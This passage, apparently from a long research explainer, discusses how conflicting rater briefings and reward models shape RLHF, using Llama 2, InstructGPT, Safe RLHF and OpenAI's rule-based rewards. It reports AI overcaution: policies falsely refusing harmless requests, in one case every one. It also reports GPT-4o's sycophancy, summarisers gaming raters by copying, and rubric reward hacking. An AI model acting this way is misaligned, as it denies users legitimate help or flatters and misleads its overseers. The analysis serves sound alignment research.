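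On some tests the two kinds of single-aim model gave nearly opposite results. One adversarial test pairs a good response with one that looks helpful but doesn't follow the instruction. The harmlessness-only models chose correctly 74% of the time and the helpfulness-only models 23% of the time. Tanwar and Atanasova suggest that harmlessness training makes a reward model more robust to deceptive responses. But the harmlessness-only models got only 16% to 38% correct on AlpacaEval, a set of comparisons between ordinary answers. They may simply have learned to give a lower score to whichever response looked more like a full answer, which would help on the adversarial test and hurt on AlpacaEval.

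The mixed models scored 21% on the same adversarial test, where they behaved like the helpfulness-only models. The balance of the data may explain this. According to Touvron and colleagues, the public dataset contains about 122,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons. If the mixed models learned from all of them, nearly three quarters of their labels concerned helpfulness.

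The study also offers some evidence of competition inside the mixed models. Tanwar and Atanasova identified the neurons (individual units of the network) that were most active in each single-aim model. About half were the same for both aims, compared with 30% expected by chance. Switching off these shared neurons in the mixed models lowered accuracy by 10 points on the harmlessness tests and 4.4 points on the helpfulness tests. Switching off the neurons specific to one aim lowered accuracy by about one point or less.

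They then copied the activity of the shared neurons from each single-aim model into the mixed model and recorded whether its accuracy changed in the same direction both times (+1) or in opposite directions (−1). On the harmlessness tests the average was −0.50, compared with +0.38 for randomly chosen neurons. On the helpfulness tests there was little sign of conflict, with an average of −0.04 compared with +0.09 for randomly chosen neurons.

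Reward models trained on mixed labels also gave scores closer to zero than single-aim models did, even when they ranked two responses correctly. Bai and colleagues had likewise found that reward models trained on both datasets were slightly underconfident. Mixing two sets of labels may therefore weaken a preference's effect on the policy without reversing it.

These results may not apply to much larger reward models. The study used models from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families, all of which have fewer than 2 billion parameters, and Anthropic's experiments suggest that larger models handle mixed labels better. The study also compares only two aims, which Anthropic had deliberately separated. Tanwar and Atanasova didn't train any policies, so the study can't show how the changes in scores would affect behaviour.

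### Separate guidelines and separate reward models

Llama 2 comes closer to having two rater pools, since it used separate guidelines and reward models for helpfulness and safety. In the helpfulness task, raters judged how well a response met the user's request. In the safety task, they wrote prompts designed to elicit unsafe behaviour and chose the safest response according to the guidelines. The paper describes two sets of instructions but not two separate groups of people. The differences between vendors mentioned earlier were in example answers written by raters, and could reflect writing ability as easily as instructions. Meta's raters had to pass tests of agreement with its criteria, one of which required matching the team's preferences on more than 26 of 31 questions.

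Each reward model did best on its own kind of data, but the differences were much smaller than in Anthropic's experiments:

| Test pairs | Helpfulness model | Safety model |
|---|---|---|
| All helpfulness pairs | 63.2% | 56.2% |
| Helpfulness pairs that raters marked "significantly better" | 80.7% | 64.6% |
| All safety pairs | 62.8% | 64.5% |
| Safety pairs that raters marked "significantly better" | 89.9% | 94.3% |

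The helpfulness model was almost as accurate on safety pairs as the safety model, and neither fell below chance on the other's data. One reason is that the helpfulness model's training data included safety comparisons, and about a tenth of the safety model's data concerned helpfulness. The researchers found this tenth especially useful when both responses in a pair were safe. The table therefore understates how much two reward models would differ if each were trained on labels produced under a single set of guidelines.

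Meta's safety guidelines may also have helped. They described a good response as one that deals with any immediate danger, explains the risks and, where possible, adds further information. A rater who followed them would often prefer an informative response to a bare refusal. Anthropic's raters only had to pick the more harmful response and had no such description. The better briefing may have reduced conflict between the two aims, but the projects also differed in their models, raters and amount of data.

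Meta also removed some potential disagreement from its data. Raters in the safety task chose between responses and labelled each one as safe or unsafe. Meta discarded every pair in which a rater preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, believing that people would also consider safer responses better. Some of these labels were probably mistakes. Others may have come from raters who thought the unsafe response was worth the risk, or who defined "unsafe" differently from their colleagues. Removing them made the safety labels more consistent but also removed some of the evidence that would have revealed differences in briefing.

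The safety guidelines themselves changed as the team identified new risks, but Touvron and colleagues don't report whether judgments shifted after each revision.

#### How Llama 2 combined the scores

During policy training, each response received one of its two scores, both of which ranged from 0 to 1:

- the safety score, if the prompt carried a tag marking it as risky or if the safety score was below 0.15
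- the helpfulness score, in all other cases

The researchers converted the chosen score to log odds and standardised the results before adding the KL penalty. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses below the 0.15 cutoff were unsafe, and the cutoff caught 55% of all unsafe responses.

Under this rule, each response's reward is based on the score from only one of the two reward models. If the prompt is untagged and the response's safety score is above the cutoff, the safety score has no further effect, even if another response scores much higher on safety. But a small difference near the cutoff can change the reward a great deal. If a response to an untagged prompt has a helpfulness score of 0.8 and a safety score of 0.16, its reward before standardising is ln(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.4. With a safety score of 0.14, the reward falls to ln(0.14 / 0.86), or about −1.8.

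Meta also trained its safety model on "safe" and "unsafe" labels, which reduced the problem of the arbitrary zero point by giving the scores a fixed meaning. This raised the share of unsafe responses scoring below 0.5 from 73% to 90%. The drawback is that the scores now depend on how strict raters are. If a second vendor taught its raters a stricter definition of "unsafe", they might make the same choices between responses and still push more responses below the cutoff.

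#### False refusals

Llama 2's chat models sometimes refused harmless requests that sounded dangerous, such as those mentioning the word "bomb" or a dessert called "sex in a pan". Touvron and colleagues studied these refusals in an experiment separate from the combined reward. They fine-tuned six versions of the model on the same helpfulness data, about 900,000 examples, and varied the amount of safety data from none to about 100,000 examples.

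More safety data made the models safer and left their average helpfulness score unchanged, but it also increased false refusals. With all the safety data, the model wrongly refused about 0.05% of the prompts in the helpfulness test sets, too few to affect the average score. The rate was much higher on 210 borderline prompts that the researchers had written to look unsafe, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack".

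Only the amount of safety data changed, so the safety data caused the increase, but it is less clear why it led to refusals. The safety guidelines may have encouraged caution, or the model may have seen too few harmless prompts containing alarming words. A third source of false refusals in Llama 2 was unrelated to raters. The team sometimes generated training responses by telling the model to be safe and responsible, and found that doing this with harmless prompts led to more refusals.

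### When raters and researchers want different things

A briefing can also conflict with what the people who wrote it want. In 2019, OpenAI trained language models to summarise news articles and Reddit posts, using labels from Scale AI's raters. The researchers described the task in written instructions and about 100 example comparisons. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* reports that the researchers told raters to penalise inaccuracy and redundancy but said nothing about copying.

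The trained models became what the researchers called "smart copiers". They copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles, though they often skipped greetings and other introductory text. Raters preferred the models' summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% of the time for news articles. They also usually preferred the first three sentences of the original text to a human summary.

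The researchers considered two explanations. One is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. Of 30 summaries checked for each dataset, 26 of the copying model's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries contained only supported statements, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained on human-written summaries. Raters who followed the instructions would therefore have rewarded copying without meaning to, and training would have made copying more common, as Shapira's theorem predicts.

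The other explanation is that some raters checked for copying as a shortcut, since it is quicker to confirm that a sentence appears in an article than to decide whether a paraphrase is true. This would help explain why raters preferred copied text to human summaries by such large margins. The researchers described a "mismatch" between the quality they wanted the model to learn and what raters evaluated. They also noticed problems late, because new labels went into training continuously and a poor rater's work could reach the reward model before anyone had assessed it.

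The starting model also mattered. After the same kind of reward training, a model that had first been trained on human-written summaries copied whole sentences only 6% of the time for Reddit posts and 30% for news. Raters still preferred the summaries from the model that copied more, 80% of the time for Reddit and 74% for news. Raters from the same vendor thus produced two very different policies, depending on what each starting model already tended to write.

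This case shows what can happen when a briefing leaves something out, but it doesn't show two rater pools in conflict, because only one vendor took part. If a second vendor had told its raters that good summaries paraphrase the source, its reward model's scores would have conflicted with the first one's on most of these summaries, although neither vendor would have broken the written instructions.

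The team's next project on summaries gives some idea of how much disagreement between raters and researchers is noise. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that taking the most common choice of three raters increased agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If each rater had independently matched the researchers 72% of the time on every pair, a majority of three would have matched them 81% of the time. The shortfall could mean that raters shared a slightly different standard from the researchers'. Very difficult pairs would also have this effect, because voting can't help much when everyone is close to guessing.

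#### Changing priorities between training and evaluation

InstructGPT's raters worked from two sets of instructions with openly different priorities. The instructions for labeling training data put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, while those for evaluating the finished models put truthfulness and harmlessness first. A response that gave a user dangerous information could therefore win a comparison during training and lose the same one during evaluation.

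This inconsistency is in the instructions and doesn't depend on having separate groups of people. It also didn't make two reward models conflict, because the evaluation labels were used only to measure the final policy. The policy was judged by a standard it had not been fully trained to meet. If such a model does poorly on harmlessness, RLHF may still have trained it exactly in line with the training labels.

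Llama 2 had a milder version of the same difference. Raters labeled helpfulness and safety in separate tasks for training, but those who compared the finished model with its competitors answered one question about which response was better, where "better" meant "helpful while also being safe and honest". Each of these raters had to decide how to weigh the three qualities, whereas in training a fixed rule determined which score counted.

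Developers can have good reasons for changing priorities: they may learn more about the risks during a project, or want an evaluation that is stricter than the training. The danger comes from reusing the evaluation labels for training. If a team later added InstructGPT's evaluation comparisons to the training data, or fitted a second reward model to them, the previously harmless difference in priorities would create conflicting reward signals.

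### Feedback from people with no briefing

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and soon withdrew it because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI's May 2025 account of the episode, comes closest to describing a case where signals from different groups of people are combined and one undermines the other.

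The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users received no guidelines, examples or feedback on their ratings, so they might have been judging accuracy, tone or whether the answer was pleasant to read. OpenAI noted that user feedback can favour more agreeable responses.

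Users' lack of briefing was only one of several differences between the two signals. They had asked the questions themselves and had a personal stake in the answers, so they might prefer agreement even after careful instruction. They rated responses during ordinary use, and only some of them left ratings. The prompts and the form of the judgment also differed. OpenAI said that users' stored memories could sometimes contribute to the problem, and it published no experiment that removed one change at a time.

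If the explanation is right, the episode shows that a second reward can cause harm without contradicting the first on most prompts. Users and trained raters presumably agree that correct, clear answers are better than confused ones. They are more likely to disagree when a user is wrong or wants reassurance, and in those cases the new signal could offset a restraint that the old one had provided. The update had looked good in OpenAI's automatic evaluations and in tests with a small group of users, although some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. Users' approval was a poor check on this problem because similar approval had helped to cause it.

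## Ways to prevent or reduce the conflict

Inconsistent briefings are easiest to deal with before labelling begins. A developer that later discovers a conflict between rater pools may have to discard months of labels, whereas OpenAI could quickly withdraw its faulty GPT-4o update. Remedies applied after labelling can locate a conflict or limit its effect, but the labels already contain it.

### One owner, shared cases and joint practice

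The simplest preventive step is to make one person or small team responsible for the guidelines of every rater pool. When a vendor's trainer asks about a hard case, this owner sends the answer to all trainers, so two trainers can't settle the same case differently. The owner also has to control the examples, since Chiang and Lee showed that these can shift labels while the written rule stays the same. Each example would include a pair of responses, the intended choice and the reason for it. Raters from different vendors would then judge the same practice pairs and discuss their differences. This is frame-of-reference training applied across pools, but most of the evidence for that method comes from job appraisal.

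The most direct evidence on preference labels comes from Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They started with a reward model that averaged 71.0 on a set of benchmarks, and added labels that the same raters had produced with three levels of guidance:

| What raters had | Reward model's average score |
|---|---|
| Only the conversation and the two responses | 71.4 |
| Notes on each pair, including a guideline for judging it | 72.1 |
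| The full protocol, with rules for each type of task and tools such as search engines | 74.2 |

Each level of guidance used a different set of pairs. Differences between the sets accounted for up to 0.6 points, so the gain from the notes alone could be mostly chance. The gain from the full protocol is too large to be chance, but the protocol combines better rules with better tools, so the gain can't be credited to the rules alone. The experiment also had no second pool of raters, so it suggests that a good briefing improves labels but doesn't show that a shared briefing reduces conflict.

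Training raters with feedback and practice may reduce the conflict. In *TofuEval* (2024), a study of model-written summaries, raters' kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, rose from 0.1 to 0.3 after extra training. Raters also explained their judgments in writing, which helped the researchers see whether a disagreement came from faulty reasoning or a gap in the guidelines. The improvement is encouraging, but 0.3 is still low and the study had no untrained comparison group.

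In *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026), seven raters judged a shared set of responses independently, resolved their disagreements in a workshop and then judged independently again. The researchers compared both rounds with three experts' labels. A developer could do the same with raters from every vendor and measure agreement between vendors before and after the workshop. The second round should use new pairs, because raters may remember the answers to old ones.

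Better agreement doesn't guarantee a better policy. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) calls the link between preference label quality and the final model's performance unclear. In an OpenAI example from *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024), raters generated four responses to each prompt and scored them from 1 to 7. Their instructions asked for a diverse set but didn't say how often the responses to a harmless request should include a refusal.

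Only a third of the harmless requests had an example of a bad refusal, so the reward model was trained on three times as many good refusals as bad ones. As a result, the policy trained against it refused every harmless request in the evaluation set. Safety data made up only 1% of the reward model's training data. The team fixed the problem by replacing one of the weaker responses to each harmless request with a refusal from a list of about 50. Agreement checks would probably have missed this problem, because the raters' scores could all have been correct. A guideline owner therefore also needs to train a policy on an early batch of labels and check its behavior.

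These measures take time. Mu and colleagues describe weekly audits of raters' work, followed by new instructions when the audits revealed gaps. A single owner can also become a bottleneck when several vendors are waiting for answers.

### Splitting the question

Raters with identical guidelines can still disagree about which response is better overall, because each rater must weigh one quality against another. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) removed that step in *Safe RLHF*. Their raters first marked each response as safe or unsafe, using 14 categories of harm. They then ranked the responses to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer can rank first for helpfulness while a refusal ranks first for harmlessness.

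For comparison, the team asked raters for a single overall preference on responses from the first round of the project. Raters agreed with one another 61.65% of the time on the overall question, compared with 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. In spot checks of a tenth of the labels, researchers approved at least 90% of the separate judgments but less than 80% of the overall ones.

These gains are useful but modest. If every rater independently gives the more common answer with the same probability, the agreement figures imply that this probability rose from 74% to 81% for helpfulness and 79% for safety. Splitting the question can't reconcile two pools that have learned different definitions of harm, but it makes the difference easier to find because the developer can see which question the pools disagree about. In Safe RLHF, both sets of labels covered the same responses, so different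 prompts could not explain a disagreement between the two reward models, whereas in Anthropic's data they could. Splitting the question requires at least two rankings instead of one.

#### A limit in place of a weight

The developer still has to combine the two signals. Dai and colleagues trained a reward model R on the helpfulness labels and a "cost model" C on the harmlessness labels. C gives harmful responses a positive score and harmless ones a negative score. The policy, with parameters θ, then has to solve a constrained problem:

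maximise J_R(θ) subject to J_C(θ) ≤ 0

J_R(θ) = E[R(x, y)] and J_C(θ) = E[C(x, y)] + d

The averages are over prompts x and the policy's responses y. Raising d makes the limit stricter. The team wanted to keep the cost of every response at or below zero, but reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so they limited the average cost. The policy can therefore meet the limit while still producing a few harmful responses, if its other responses are very safe.

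To solve the problem, the team turned it into a contest between the policy and a multiplier λ:

min over θ, max over λ ≥ 0, of −J_R(θ) + λJ_C(θ)

The multiplier is an adjustable weight on safety. It grows while the average cost is above the limit and shrinks when the policy meets the limit, so training doesn't keep pushing for more safety once responses are safe enough. This addresses the problem Anthropic had when its policy became too cautious.

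The team compared this method with seven fixed weights, from 0.01 to 100. Very high and very low weights improved one quality at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but as judged by GPT-4, they still improved the policy less than the constraint did. Over three rounds of training, the share of harmful responses on the team's test prompts fell from 53% to 2.5%. The constraint was not the only cause, because each round also brought new labels and the later rounds added prompts from researchers who had tried to provoke harmful answers.

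A constraint also removes the extra weight that a pool with more uniform raters gets in a sum, because if d is zero, doubling all of C's scores doesn't change which policies meet the limit. The zero point matters instead, and as with Llama 2's safety score, it depends on how strictly raters define "unsafe". A stricter definition would make the policy give up more helpfulness to meet the limit.

### Keeping records and reviewing conflicts

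A developer can diagnose a conflict after labelling only if it knows where each label came from. Storing the rater, pool, trainer and briefing version with every label takes almost no effort, and it lets the developer discard or relabel only the affected batches when a guideline turns out to be wrong.

The same records make it possible to model pool effects. If two briefings differ on length, the developer could fit one reward model r for all the pools and add a separate weight on length, bₖ, for each pool k:

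ln [P(A preferred) / P(B preferred)] = r(A) − r(B) + bₖx

As in the earlier equation for length, x is how much longer A is than B. The policy would then train on r alone. The method needs linking items and a decision about which standard is right. Setting one pool's b to zero makes that pool's view of length the standard, while setting the average of the b's to zero adopts a compromise that nobody may have wanted. The method also corrects only for measured features.

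Another option is to send the most contested responses back for review. Liu and colleagues, whose reward model had approved of advice on dumping toxic chemicals, developed a procedure for this in *Targeting Misalignment*. It works as follows:

1. The starting model writes several responses to each prompt (eight in the main experiments).
2. The developer ranks them by how probable the starting model finds them, and again by their reward scores. Kendall's tau measures how well the rankings match. It is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.
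3. If tau is below a threshold, the developer calculates a conflict score for each response. This is the absolute difference between its standardised reward and its standardised log probability.
4. Prompts with a high average conflict score go to reviewers, starting with the highest if the budget is limited.
5. The developer retrains the reward model on the reviewers' judgments, trains the policy against it and can then repeat the process.

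The team tested this with deliberately incomplete models. For the safety task, the starting model had learned seven categories of harm and the reward model eight, with only one in common. A separate, stronger reward model scored the results, and lower scores meant safer responses. Ordinary training gave an average score of 3.92, reviewing random responses gave −0.64, and reviewing the same number of the most conflicted responses gave −2.90. On a helpfulness task, where higher scores were better, the averages were −2.32, 1.03 and 3.36, in the same order.

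Targeted review beat random review in all 12 reported comparisons, which is good evidence that conflict helps identify what needs checking. The team also found that stricter thresholds gave better results with fewer reviews, and attributes this to selecting more extreme conflicts. But random review also improved as the number of reviews fell, which this explanation doesn't account for. The reviewers were language models, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would resolve these cases.

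The procedure compares a starting model with one reward model, but a developer could adapt it to compare two pools' reward models by replacing the log probability with the second model's score. In the painkiller example, the two pools' reward models rank the three responses in opposite orders, so tau is −1. The conflict scores are about 2.4 for the full answer, 0.1 for the hedged answer and 2.3 for the refusal. A reviewer would see at once that the pools disagree about whether to answer.

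That reviewer should be the guideline owner, because raters from either pool would only apply their own pool's standard. The adapted method would also miss any mistake that both pools share.

### Replacing some judgments with written rules

A developer can avoid briefing a second pool by writing its standard down and having a language model apply it. Mu and colleagues did this for safety. They broke OpenAI's policy into simple statements about a response, such as "contains a short apology", "refuses" and "is judgmental". A grader model estimated the probability that each statement was true. The total reward for response y to prompt x was:

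R_total(x, y) = R_helpful(x, y) + Σ wᵢφᵢ(x, y)

R_helpful is an ordinary reward model trained on people's judgments of helpfulness. Each φᵢ is the grader's probability that a statement is true or that the response belongs to a broader class such as "ideal", and wᵢ is its weight. The weights depend on what the policy requires for each kind of request, so a refusal can earn a reward when the request is dangerous and a penalty when the request is harmless.

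To set the weights, the team generated responses whose correct order followed from the rules, such as a perfect refusal, two clumsy refusals and a dangerous answer. They adjusted the weights to make the total reward of a better response exceed that of a worse one by at least 1. If the helpfulness model scores the dangerous answer 2 points above the perfect refusal, the rule-based score for the refusal has to be at least 3 points higher than for the dangerous answer.

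People still had a role, but a smaller one. Researchers labelled 518 responses to check and improve the grader's instructions. The team compared the resulting policy with one trained only on helpfulness labels and one that also used human safety labels. Those labels came from raters with months of experience of similar instructions, after the team had corrected the shortage of bad refusals. Researchers who didn't know which model had written each response judged the results:

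| Training data | No unsafe content | No needless refusal | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Helpfulness and human safety labels | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Helpfulness labels and written rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of the first two columns, so it is high only when both are. The written rules had the highest F1 because they avoided most of the needless refusals that the human labels caused. A developer more concerned about unsafe responses than needless refusals would still choose the human labels, which allowed none. The policy with no safety training had an F1 of 95.8, only 1.3 points behind the rules. Its weakness was clearer on dangerous requests from real users, where an automatic check found that 69% of its responses were safe, compared with 96% for the rules and almost 100% for the human labels.

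The comparison doesn't show that a model applies rules better than people do. The human judgments affected training only through a reward model, which can lose part of the standard, while the grader's verdicts were used directly in the reward. The researchers who judged the responses also knew the policy very well, so the test measured how closely each model followed OpenAI's own standard.

When Mu and colleagues added the written rules to a reward model trained on the human safety labels, needless refusals fell by 16 percentage points. Adding the rules to a reward model trained on outdated safety labels cut needless refusals by 10 points and made the policy safer. Written rules can therefore partly correct a reward model whose raters worked from an old standard. They suit behaviour that is easy to describe, and the team expects them to be harder to write for tasks such as judging an essay.

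### Whether rules and model graders bring the conflict back

A written standard can contradict itself. In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) examined the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. One rule is that the model shouldn't change parts of a text the user didn't ask it to change, and another is that code should normally run without syntax errors. If a user submits broken code, asks for explanatory comments and wants only code in return, the model can't follow both rules.

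The researchers divided the document into 405 rules, which make more than 80,000 possible pairs. They grouped related rules and asked a language model to look for conflicts within each group. To report one, the model had to describe a concrete situation in which both rules applied, no response could satisfy both, and nothing else in the document resolved the conflict. It reported 13 conflicts, and the researchers confirmed five, at a cost of $11.12 each. A guideline owner could run the same check on two vendors' instructions together before labelling starts. People would still have to review the results, since most of the reported conflicts weren't real.

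Different graders can also interpret the same text differently, so giving them the same document doesn't guarantee that they will apply the same standard. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, gave the full Model Spec to three leading models of the time and asked whether various responses complied with it. Any two of them agreed about 70% of the time, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.42. Much of the disagreement came from interpreting the principles differently. Newer models may agree more.

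Rewording the instructions can change even a single grader's verdict. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two model judges on ten questions, using two equivalent versions of the instructions and 20 trials per version. The response a judge usually preferred changed between versions in 5 of the 20 judge-question pairs. The sample is small, and preferences were especially unstable on questions that were already close.

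Graders can also ignore changes that should affect their verdicts. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of the grading criterion for 1,000 health conversations while leaving the responses unchanged. The judge should have reversed its verdict every time, but it did so for only 17% of responses from one model and 32% of those from another.

Conflicting briefings could go unnoticed if graders don't follow their instructions. Two vendors might give their graders opposite rules and still get similar labels, because the graders mostly follow their own habits. The developer would see high agreement and conclude that the standards matched. An easy way to test whether a grader is following its instructions at all is to reverse a rule and check whether the verdicts change.

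Developers can also directly measure how sensitive a judge is to wording. *JudgeSense* (2026) is a benchmark of 880 items that a judge assesses under two equivalent instructions. It measures stability separately from accuracy, so a judge that makes the same mistakes under both wordings gets a perfect stability score. Judges also contradict themselves when the wording stays the same, so a fair test has to subtract that noise. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) recommends treating a fully reworded instruction as a new measuring instrument and testing it from the start. In *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026), converting a rubric into a fixed scoring specification and then adjusting the distribution of scores kept results fairly stable when researchers reworded or reordered the criteria.

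The rule for combining criteria can matter as much as their wording. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found that when criteria were combined in a weighted sum, a policy learned to satisfy many easy ones and miss a critical one. Its medical answers covered more points but were less appropriate than the untrained model's. Requiring related criteria to be met together improved appropriateness without reducing coverage. Two teams with identical rubrics could therefore produce different policies if one added up the criteria and the other required them to be met together.

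Rubrics can share a bias as well. In the collections studied in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), 90% of the weight was on criteria that rewarded responses for including something. After training, the policy met 42.5% of those criteria, up from 27.6%, but it met slightly fewer of the criteria about avoiding errors and other faults than before. Comparing the rubrics with one another would not have revealed the bias, because they shared it.

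### The case against a single standard

Most of these remedies push every pool towards one standard. If that standard is wrong, they replace variance between pools with a shared error, which the survey research calls bias. Mu and colleagues mention raters who, when judging responses to people at risk of self-harm, favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which is no help to someone in another country. If a guideline owner had made the number part of the model answer, every pool would have learned to reward it. With separate briefings, a pool outside the US might have objected, and the disagreement would have exposed the mistake.

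A single standard can also erase real differences in what people want. Padmakumar and colleagues asked three people to estimate, for 150 pairs of responses, how many out of ten users would prefer each one. A reward model's predictions correlated at 0.80 with these estimates when the question had one correct answer, but at only 0.57 when it had several. The model had learned from data in which one person usually judged each pair, so one answer to a question like "What's the best season of the year?" could appear to be the clear winner.

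The team then had a language model judge every training pair ten times and required a smaller score gap where its verdicts were split. This raised the correlation on questions with several good answers to 0.63 and left the other correlation almost unchanged. The method preserves some disagreement, but it relies on a language model to predict where people would disagree.

Benchmarks may make standardisation look better than it is. Liu and colleagues at Skywork took some of the labels they had discarded, reversed them to match their human-guided judgments, and added them to the training data. The reward model's average score rose from 85.8 to 88.6. Some of the original labels were surely mistakes, but others may have recorded a reasonable minority view. If a benchmark counts only one response as correct, a developer can raise the score by removing both kinds of label.

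The best reply to the objection is to standardise only what is meant to be uniform, which follows Coyne's advice to choose the raters' role separately for each quality being rated. A company can train every pool to follow its house style and remove raters who don't. For community standards of offensiveness, Coyne advises against testing raters on the designers' answers or requiring them to agree, and would record the share of raters on each side instead of a majority verdict. Agreement is a reasonable check on questions of fact, but a developer that wants to catch its own errors also needs some experts who have not learned its answers.

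Raters need a consistent briefing even when a question has no set answer. If a developer wants to compare views of offensiveness in two countries, both rater pools need the same question, the same definitions and equally neutral examples. Otherwise the developer can't tell a difference in culture from a difference between trainers. The guideline owner's job on these questions is to keep the instructions the same and the trainers' opinions out of the briefing.

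This approach costs more, since each quality needs its own raters, checks and perhaps its own reward model. Coyne acknowledges that it also does not settle how much weight each quality should get when they conflict. He points out that any single reward already contains such a weighting, even if no one chose it. He adds that developers have to decide whether the designers, experts or the public should set it.
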